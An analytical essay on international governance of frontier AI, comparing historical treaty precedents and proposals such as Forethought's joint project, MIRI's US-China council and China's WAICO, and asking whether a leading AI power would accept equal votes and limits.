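The Baruch Plan looks like the closest precedent for an AI treaty between rivals, because it dealt with a new and dangerous technology in which one state was ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe list important differences: private companies lead AI development, the technology already has great economic value, and verification looks harder. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack also gains less and less from building more, while there is no obvious level of AI capability at which an advantage stops mattering. All these differences make a leading power less willing to accept limits. But today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider their interests less opposed.

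The Coal and Steel Community is relevant because coal and steel, like AI, had both civilian and military uses. The United States would be in France's position if it became convinced that China was about to overtake it. But West Germany was under occupation and wanted its sovereignty back, which gave it a strong reason to accept outside control. The United States has nothing comparable to offer China. France's rejection of a common army is also a bad sign for shared AI rules, since governments increasingly treat the most capable systems as military assets.

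A strong state may accept equal votes if the body's task is narrow and members broadly agree on it, as Germany did at the European Central Bank. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, but no comparable measure exists for whether an AI system is safe, so an independent AI authority would have far more room for the kind of dispute that Germany lost in 2012. Central banks can also correct many mistakes at their next meeting, while an AI authority that approved a dangerous model might not be able to reverse its decision.

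Intelsat resembles a joint AI project more than a treaty limiting AI. An American company led the work on a commercial technology, and allied governments gradually gained influence over it, which is why Intelsat has inspired a proposal for an international AI body. But Intelsat did not stop the United States from launching military satellites, and the Soviet Union was not a member, so it offers little guidance on how to get a rival to accept the same limits.

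The seabed negotiations are closest to AI in their timing, because governments wrote rules for an industry whose size and technology they could only guess at. By 1994, many of the 1982 rules looked outdated. AI is changing much faster, so a treaty that takes twelve years to repair would be of little use. But staying out of an AI agreement might risk a catastrophe, whereas staying out of the seabed regime risked the loss of some mining income.

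These five cases are famous because a powerful state offered something unusual or because the negotiations were dramatic, so they are not a random sample. In the 266 organisations that Blake and Payton studied, equal votes with majority rule were the most common arrangement, and most of those bodies attract little attention. Famous cases leave out many occasions when strong states accepted equal votes without much trouble, often because the body had little power. They also leave out occasions when a strong state rejected equality so early that nobody drafted a treaty. The successes and failures among these five cases therefore cannot show how likely a leading AI power is to accept equal status.

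## How equal are the proposed international bodies for frontier AI?

Several writers on AI policy have designed international bodies in enough detail to compare them with these precedents. The designs differ in who belongs, who votes, whose AI work the rules limit, who can leave, and why the leading power would join. The most detailed design, Forethought's, is modelled on Intelsat and gives the United States a majority of the votes. The design with the strictest limits gives China the same voting power as the United States and America's allies no vote.

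### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought proposes that a group of democracies build AGI together under a treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries and very large companies could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out makes Chinese membership more likely. China could join as an ordinary member, but Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

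Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies could own equity without voting. The United States would have 52 percent, the other eight founders would have 15 percent between them, and later members could buy up to 23 percent. The last 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning they have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. Half of this reserve would be split equally between countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 percent of the total.

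Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company builds the system, what values it may have, when to deploy it, who may join and how to change the treaty.

The United States could block any major decision because all the other members together have only 48 percent of the votes. To pass one, it would need almost 15 more percentage points and the support of five other founders. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally, each has about 1.9 percent, so the United States and five of them would reach only 61.4 percent. The other 5.3 points would have to come from later members or from all three remaining founders. Any four of the smaller founders could also block a major decision, although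 together they have less than 8 percent of the votes.

These figures assume that all the equity carries votes, which is unlikely at first. Forethought would sell the later members' 23 percent in stages, and countries that are in good standing but haven't joined would presumably not vote. If only the founders' equity counts at the start, the United States would have 52 of 67 points, or 78 percent, and would meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Only the rule about six founders would then restrain it. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that rule out, so the United States could begin with full control of even the major decisions.

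The draft also limits training outside the project. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors would have to be able to check that the model wouldn't do much to automate AI research. The rule is the same for every member, but approving a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve its own companies' runs and refuse everyone else's. Punishing a violation is a major decision, so the United States could also block any penalty against itself.

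Forethought's proposed treaty is closer to Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, which kept the United States in control, than to the permanent one of 1973. It is also temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years after AGI is developed, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But Intelsat's partners entered their second negotiation with more experience and satellite plans of their own. The AGI project's partners would probably have less to bargain with than at the start, because they would have given up large training runs and the United States might already control half of the computers running AGI.

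### What the United States would get from it

The simplest attraction for the United States is sharing the cost. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Since founders invest in proportion to their equity, the other eight founders would add about 29 cents to each dollar the United States invests. They would also take their share of the profits, so sharing the cost helps only if the United States cannot raise the money alone or doesn't want to carry all the risk.

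A secure supply of chips may be worth more. Partners could give American buyers priority, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand, and strengthen their cyber defences. They could also promise to sell the most advanced chips only to the project, and nothing to countries not in good standing. Export controls already do some of this, but Washington has to press each supplier again whenever it wants tighter rules.

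The project would also make it harder for one country or leader to control superintelligence. Forethought expects partner governments to demand checks on American power because they would fear it. Many Americans might welcome these checks for their own sake, and researchers who would refuse to work on a purely American government project might join this one. A president who wanted sole control would see the same checks as a drawback.

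Votes alone would not protect the partners if the US government seized the project, so Forethought also proposes kill switches and encrypted models. The kill switches give the partners much more equal power than the votes do, because New Zealand would have perhaps 2 percent of the votes but could shut the project down as easily as the United States could.

To protect stored models, Forethought suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which would split the encryption key into nine shares, one for each founder. Any six shares would be enough to recover the key, and five would reveal nothing about it. The United States would therefore need the shares of five other founders to unlock a stored model. But with ordinary methods a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that seized a working data centre might find a usable copy in its memory, and half of the data centres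 would be in the United States.

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so partners would have no clear right to leave if the United States used its majority against them. Forethought has become more hesitant about an international project since it first wrote the plan, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems safe.

### Inspecting the inspectors

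Belfield describes a similar joint project, led by the United States with its allies and companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining private projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. So China would face a finished project whose rules it had no part in writing.

The other institutions Belfield proposes would leave AI development where it is and check how each country regulates it. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would first test frontier models, then agree on safeguards, monitor whether countries apply them, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.

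A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate, because only states whose rules the agency had certified could import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were still where they should be. Belfield thinks this could work better than nuclear export controls. Many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

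*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposed a related system called jurisdictional certification. An international body would set standards and certify whole countries, while each government would license and inspect its own companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips.

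*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping, and to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, as precedents. All three monitor whether countries adopt the agreed rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them.

Certification should suit a strong state fairly well. American officials would still inspect American laboratories, and foreigners would mainly check whether those officials did their job. A leading power would give up much less under certification than under the organisation that *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed. That organisation would start as a forum for debate and could later gain binding powers to make laws, settle disputes and enforce its decisions.

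The leading power would also give up less control by accepting equal votes here, because members would vote on standards and certificates, not on each training run. Each member of the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board has one vote, and the countries most advanced in nuclear technology are guaranteed a seat. An AI agency that copied this board would give the United States a permanent seat but no veto.

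Punishment is the weak point of equal-status rules. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force found that the United States did too little to identify the real owners of companies, but it never put the country on its list of states under increased monitoring. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The same standard applied to every country, but the others could hardly isolate the centre of the world's financial system.

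An AI certificate might have the same problem. American companies import most of their advanced chips from Taiwan, so losing access under the Secure Chips Agreement could hurt the United States as much as anyone, but Taiwan would have to cut off the country it relies on for protection. Chip access therefore gives most states a strong reason to follow the rules, but it does little to explain why the United States would. The main gain for the United States would be knowing that nobody was secretly training a dangerous model abroad.

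### A council of the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty to prevent superintelligence that would be open to all countries. An Executive Council would govern it, and only the two leading states, the United States and China, would sit on the council at first. The council would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. It would appoint a director-general and set the budget, which council members would pay, and it could overrule the treaty's technical staff. Other states might join the council later if they have enough power or control something essential to AI. Until then, the two members could invite them to discussions but would not have to give them a vote.

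The director-general could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Otherwise, the limits would stay the same unless the United States and China both agreed to change them. The United States could therefore prevent China from permanently tightening the limits, but it could not loosen them for its own companies without China's agreement.

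The United States and China would also have equal inspection powers. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so an American company could not start one without a Chinese official's approval, and vice versa. A French company would need the same two approvals, although France has no vote on the council. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

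The rules for surprise inspections are less equal. Scher and colleagues model them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, but their AI treaty would require every council member to agree first. The United States and China would therefore be the only countries able to veto searches of their own suspected sites. They would also watch each other with satellites, spies and whistleblowers, which would make a veto less damaging, but other members would still depend on what those two governments choose to reveal.

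Fear of disaster is the main reason for the United States to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused but others continued, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, but argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade both to join. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would still refuse at that level of risk if it valued winning more than about 1.4 times as much as the agreement.

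The equal limit might also favour the United States more than it seems to. Existing models would stay in use, but nobody could train a new one above the limit or add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an old one. Research into better methods would stop too. This would largely freeze the United States' lead over China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual one. On that view, China could reject a treaty even if it gave China an equal vote and an equal limit, because China would start from behind.

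Whatever the notice period, a state that left the treaty would lose access to AI chips and face sanctions. If it pursued superintelligence, members could go further and disrupt its work. These threats would strongly deter a country that imports its chips, but they would have less effect on the United States, which designs most AI chips and could try to keep its suppliers' cooperation.

### How a limit loosens or ends

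A leading power gives up much more if a limit has no end. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the training limit step by step, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. None of the arms control and environmental agreements in Finke's survey specifies what must be achieved for the whole agreement to end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the real risk, respect sovereignty, can be verified and have worked before, roughly in that order of importance. Most do badly on at least one count:

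- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and developers can prepare for it.
- Members could loosen the limit after a period without AI accidents. But a state that wanted to keep its rivals bound could cause accidents on purpose, and safe use of today's systems says little about tomorrow's.
- Members could wait until they have set up a joint AI project. If the condition names a state that must take part, that state can keep everyone bound by refusing.
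- Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide, but nobody has agreed how much would be enough.

Finke therefore recommends deciding later. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering runaway AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would then have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

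Every member would have the same say over what replaces the limit, but the limit would end after five years unless members agreed to new conditions or an extension. That default favours a country that wants to race, because the United States could reject both options and let the limit end. Joining would therefore risk at most five years of restraint, which makes the treaty much easier for it to accept. Weaker members would be assured of equal constraints only for those five years.

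Members could also withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke would omit this right if no country outside the treaty could catch up. Even the leading power would then have no individual right to leave before the five years were over.

Unlike the other treaties in the survey, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended for everyone within two years if a single member gave notice, so nobody had to stay bound after a rival left. But it allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan later demanded parity, and it gave notice in 1934. The unequal terms lasted only as long as the weaker power accepted them, which is a bad sign for an AI treaty that holds China to a lower limit.

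### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for a coalition of like-minded democracies that would gradually admit other countries that met its standards. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, and help defend one another against hostile uses of AI. They would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. They would also coordinate the safety rules that Amodei wants for the United States. Under those rules, independent testers would examine powerful models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block a model's release.

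The coalition could not outvote any member, because each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The common standards would also apply to American companies, but only while Washington chose to apply them. This arrangement suits a leading power, which keeps its sovereignty and most of its lead while its partners help enforce export controls. Amodei considers the lead vital, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions that hold back its Chinese competitors.

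China has a larger place in the later essays. In September Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. The steps need not come in that order. In November Amodei described the third step as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China might then accept the same safety limits as the United States but still have worse access to chips. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times said the plan aimed to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". That is an overstatement because the plan includes talks with China, but China would join after others had written many of the rules.

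Ryan (2026) makes a broader criticism in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute. He argues that a biological weapon or runaway AI system could harm people inside and outside the coalition, yet the coalition could not inspect the countries it left out, and those countries would have little reason to obey rules they had no part in making. He adds that the June essay treats developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyber defences leave many of them badly exposed. He wants the UN General Assembly to start talks on verification, the most exposed states to have a central role in setting standards, and a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition to restrict the most dangerous systems.

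The best reply is that countries often follow rules they didn't write when they benefit. Most states cannot make advanced chips, so a coalition that offers chips to everyone who meets its standards gives them a strong reason to comply. The coalition could also start work without waiting for Russia or China to agree. This reply is fairly convincing for a country such as Brazil or Kenya.

The incentive to comply is much weaker for China, which trains its own models and is already subject to the chip restrictions. A penalty encourages compliance only if complying removes it. Amodei's June essay allows for this in principle, since any country that meets the standards can eventually join. But those standards include giving up AI-powered repression, which the Chinese government is unlikely to do, and the November essay proposes keeping the export controls even while the two countries cooperate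 on safety. China would need another reason to accept the limits, such as fear of an accident.

Ryan's nuclear precedent, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also has a weakness. He praises it because it was designed for rivals as well as friends, but it brought in the rival superpowers by letting them keep their weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which he also discusses, is closer to equality because it bans the weapons for every member. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol to let inspectors check compliance, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said inspections could expose biodefence work and company secrets without reliably catching cheats. Ryan concludes that governments should start early on verification for AI. But the same objections would be at least as strong for AI, and they came from the United States, the state whose consent matters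 most.

### Does any proposal offer equal votes and equal limits?

The table compares the main proposals. Its first row shows that the same written rule can constrain some states more than others.

| Proposal | Who belongs | Who votes | Whose AI work is limited | Who can leave | Why the United States would join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's joint project | Nine founders, then others | By equity, with 52 percent for the United States | All members on paper, but the United States can approve its own runs | No clear right | Control, shared costs, secure chips |
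| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Potentially all states | One vote each, if it copies the nuclear agency's board | All certified states | A state that stops complying loses chip imports | Assurance about training abroad |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | Potentially all states | Members set common standards | All certified states | A state that gives up its certificate loses trade | Market access and common standards |
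| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Potentially all states | The United States and China, each with a veto | All members equally | Leaving means losing chips and facing sanctions | Fear of catastrophe |
| Finke's five-year limit | NATO members and China, in the main scenario | Every member must agree on what follows | All members equally | Any member, on four months' notice | Fear of catastrophe, with an early end |
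| Amodei's coalition | Democracies first | Nobody can outvote a member | All members, through their own laws | Any member | Keeping its lead and its sovereignty |

The proposals more often combine equal limits with unequal votes. The clearest example is Scher and colleagues' treaty, under which most countries would obey the same training limit as the United States but have no say in changing it. The United States and China, however, would have both the same limit and equal votes. Forethought's proposal would instead give America's allies some influence and China almost none. An American government might find China's equal vote under the treaty easier to accept than it sounds, because China could use it to block changes but not to impose them.

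Finke's arrangement comes closest to offering both to a larger group, but it is prone to deadlock. NATO's 32 members and China would all have to accept the conditions for loosening the limit. If each of the 33 governments had an independent 95 percent chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only 18 percent of the time. Allies would often decide together, which improves the odds, but a single government could still block the change. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide instead. If that subset were the United States and China, the other 31 would be in the same position as under Scher and colleagues' proposal.

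A certification agency could avoid the deadlock by giving members equal votes and setting standards by majority. It would then offer equality in both senses, provided that other members were willing to withdraw certification from the United States, which designs most of their chips. Equality in Ryan's United Nations body would probably also depend on members' willingness to enforce the rules against the United States. The United States might accept equality in either body because it expected the other members never to enforce it.

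## What have the United States and China accepted so far?

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit on frontier AI that other states could enforce, though both had accepted weaker commitments. The United States opposed a role for the United Nations, but it arranged safety talks with China and signed a supply-chain declaration with nine partners. China founded an organisation that gives every member an equal vote but sets no limits on what Chinese companies may train.

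### The United States at the United Nations

In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The Trump administration has been much more hostile. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He wanted sovereign nations to cooperate without a bureaucracy above them.

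A month earlier, the Assembly had set the terms for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with at most two of any one nationality. They summarise research each year but don't prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies and researchers, and first met in July 2026. Neither body deals with military AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

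The United States let the August resolution pass without a vote. But in February 2026, it voted against the panel's 40 members in the Assembly. It lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel a serious overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

The vote fits the argument that a leading power does better by staying out, but the American lead can't be the whole explanation. American models were already ahead in March 2024, when the United States was sponsoring UN resolutions on AI. The change of president clearly mattered. The burden on AI developers does not explain much either, because the panel cannot inspect a data centre or delay a model. The administration seems to have objected in principle to international authority over AI, or to have worried that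 the panel's reports would strengthen later calls for rules.

The result also shows the risk the United States would take in a body with equal votes, since even close allies voted against the United States. They risked little by doing so, because the outcome had few consequences. A vote to restrict American companies might have gone differently, particularly if Washington had threatened to retaliate.

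### A dialogue and an incident channel with China

The Trump administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability. The two leaders also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither side had explained which incidents would call for using it or what each would have to tell the other.

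Little of this was clearer two months later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. But VOA (2026) reported that the channel was not yet operating and that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they had agreed only in principle to explore a system for notifying each other of incidents.

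The Cold War offers a more developed model. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they signed an agreement that required each to tell the other immediately about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel doesn't specify any event that either government must report, so neither could accuse the other of breaking a promise by staying silent.

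A channel is also useless if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

If the two governments do agree on a duty to report, it would probably burden the United States more, even with the same wording for both. American companies train the most capable systems, so new kinds of failure will often appear in their systems first, and each report could reveal something about a system China doesn't yet have. In return, the United States would get warnings about accidents it might not otherwise discover in time. It would still decide what to report, because the arrangement includes no inspections.

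The channel supports the view that a leading power will accept equal terms when it gives up little by doing so and both sides fear the same accident. A lead in AI does not protect the United States from a Chinese system that gets out of control, or from a Chinese general who mistakes an American malfunction for an attack. The channel is weak evidence that a leading power would accept more demanding terms, since Trump said at the same summit that he would neither slow down nor share the American lead.

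Washington also kept safety apart from access to technology. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. In its account of the meeting, China called for closer coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chips. So China was willing to discuss safety on equal terms while its access to chips got worse, though it had not yet had to give up anything important in the talks.

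### Human involvement in military decisions

At their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding about the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

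In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions but is less well documented, since its clearest wording comes from an interview with one American official.

The understanding applies the same standard to both countries, but neither published account defines "involved". A human could be involved by approving every strike, or by approving a target list in the morning and letting an AI system choose when to attack. It would also be very hard for outsiders to check whether an officer had made a decision or simply accepted a machine's recommendation.

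Other states can learn little about either government's intentions from the understanding. An aggressive government could accept it as easily as a cautious one, because both could keep using AI to plan operations and find targets. The understanding may still be useful if it helps officers in either country resist pressure to automate. Both governments have a selfish reason to want it, since neither wants its own weapons to start a war by accident.

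### Pax Silica and the G20

The United States has made broader commitments to its partners, but they concern supply chains. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative that began in December 2025. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine other participants had signed a new declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The nine were the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

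VOA reports that the declaration covers sensitive technology (such as AI components and the materials used to make them) and critical infrastructure (such as ports, energy and computer networks). The signatories say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. They also call for coordinated action against economic coercion and supply disruptions.

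This declaration sets out aims shared by ten governments, but it gives the other nine no vote through which to restrain the United States. Its general wording makes it more multilateral, in Ruggie's sense, than ten separate deals would be. The promise to oppose economic coercion could in theory also protect the partners from the United States. But nobody is assigned to decide whether an American export restriction counts as coercion, so a partner that felt mistreated could only complain or leave.

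Pax Silica supports the argument that even a leading power needs other states. When the State Department launched the initiative, it said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use that reliance to apply pressure. In return for help from suppliers such as Japan and South Korea, the United States accepted coordination on security but no limits on its own frontier AI. This is roughly what one would expect if the suppliers had some leverage but were not using it together to demand equal rules. The Netherlands and Taiwan are major absences from the list of signatories.

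China's Foreign Ministry objected to Pax Silica, saying that AI should benefit everyone and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups. The State Department had said that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country. The criticism is fair about membership, since China is not in the group and one of the declaration's aims is to stop smuggling. It is less convincing as a complaint about inequality among the members, who all signed the same text.

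The G20 would give the United States a forum that includes China and several large developing countries. It decides by consensus, so a majority could not impose anything on the United States. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, and the summit near Miami is due on 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). The summit had therefore produced no results by early December.

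Preparations for the G20 summit in Miami suggest that AI rules for all members are not a priority. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for another meeting between Trump and Xi. If the sources are right, this is a clear example of a leading power preferring a bilateral deal even when a multilateral forum could not outvote it.

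### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has done the opposite at the UN and beyond. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, along with a thirteen-point plan for global AI governance (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

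SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's first 37 countries, which include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and Serbia. None of the 37 signed the Pax Silica declaration, and China is the only one whose companies train models near the frontier.

The text of the agreement is public, and Magliveras has analysed it article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It aims to spread access to the technology, match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, align technical standards, and address risks. Any state may apply to join, including the United States. The organisation's two main parts are a Council, in which all members sit, and a Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions.

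The main rules are:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quorum | Two-thirds of all members |
| Decisions | Consensus, or two-thirds of members present and voting if consensus fails |
| Funding | Annual contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's classes, plus outside money that the Council approves |
| Exit | At least one year's written notice, with existing debts still due |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications |

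The voting rule counts members and ignores how much each pays, so China has one vote out of 38 and no veto. If all 38 vote, 26 can pass a decision and 13 can block one. China would need 12 allies to stop something it disliked. At the minimum quorum of 26, 18 votes would be enough, which is less than half the membership. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29 members, but with the minimum quorum of 20 all voting, the number is 14.)

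How much China gave up depends on how often the other members would unite against it. If each of the other 37 members independently had a 50 percent chance of supporting a proposal that China opposes, the proposal would pass only about 1 percent of the time. With a 70 percent chance, it would pass more than half the time. The rules therefore allow China to lose a vote on a popular measure, but this is less likely in practice because the Council must exhaust every effort to reach consensus before voting, and many members depend on China for trade and loans.

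WAICO's funding rules could give China more influence than its single vote does. The Postal Union has ten contribution classes and a further one for the poorest members, so richer countries pay more. WAICO may also accept money from other international organisations, companies and individuals, as long as the money does not distort its work. Chinese companies could therefore pay for training programmes that they would also supply. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and whoever runs its Secretariat will prepare the proposals that members vote on. In Malis and colleagues' models, control over expert staff can matter as much as votes.

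China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November that the Russian government had also accepted it. That would leave one more ratification before WAICO could start work. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

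If WAICO started with three members, two would make a quorum and could take decisions for an organisation meant to serve the whole world. Magliveras worries that it would then amount to a bilateral arrangement, and that some members might leave if few others joined.

WAICO will legally require its members to pay their contributions and follow its procedures, but nothing in its stated functions would stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model. Magliveras thinks it could later produce binding principles without a new treaty. If WAICO tried to apply them to frontier training, China would face losing an important vote for the first time, and its respect for the voting rule would mean much more than it does now.

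### Why China offers equal votes

The Chinese government presents WAICO as a response to developing countries. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that China's early ratification showed its sincerity and that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. At the opening, Xi promised to help these countries and prevent a "new historical injustice" in AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who also attended, said that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

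China also has more selfish reasons. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing is courting the Global South for help in setting international norms for AI. China's main attraction for these countries is cheap models that anyone can download and adapt. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have had nearly a billion downloads. China has also outlined plans for about 5,000 training places through forums such as the African Union and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

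A state in second place has good reason to add equal votes to this package. Suppose a developing country is choosing which technology to build its public services around. It values the American offer at 10, because the models are better, and the Chinese offer at 8. A seat in an organisation that takes its views seriously is worth another 3, which brings the Chinese offer to 11. China gives up little by offering the seat, as long as members vote only on training courses and technical standards. The United States was already ahead at 10 to 8, so it had no reason to offer a seat until China did.

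This competition could eventually improve the terms that weaker states get from Washington. A country with a good Chinese alternative loses less by refusing an American offer, and in bargaining models, a better outside option brings better terms. American unpredictability makes the alternative more attractive. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová mentions brief export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models and says that China might look like the more stable partner. So far, the United States has responded with Pax Silica, which invites richer countries and suppliers but offers no votes.

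WAICO is still poor evidence of what a leading power would do. An equal training limit would require the leading state to give up much more than the state behind it. In Aarne and Petrie's game, a state that will probably lose the race can gain from equal terms that the leader would refuse, even if both governments have the same attitude to equality.

China might behave differently if it took the lead. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. A state that is catching up gains users by giving its models away, but once its models are the best available, it has more to gain by withholding them and gives up more by granting their users an equal vote.

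WAICO is an example of a dominant member accepting formal equality. China may be second to the United States in AI, but it is by far the strongest AI power inside the organisation, and it accepted the same vote as Lesotho and Dominica. This fits Stone and colleagues' point that rivalry with another great power can make a strong state more generous to weaker partners. But WAICO shows only that a strong state will share votes in a body that does not restrict its most important companies.

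### Criticism of the Chinese organisation

The most common criticism is that WAICO will promote state control of information in the name of equality. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that China uses phrases such as "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. He expects WAICO to spread the idea that each government may control its digital networks without interference on human rights grounds. WAICO could do this by training officials and setting technical standards, and its members could then promote the idea in more influential bodies.

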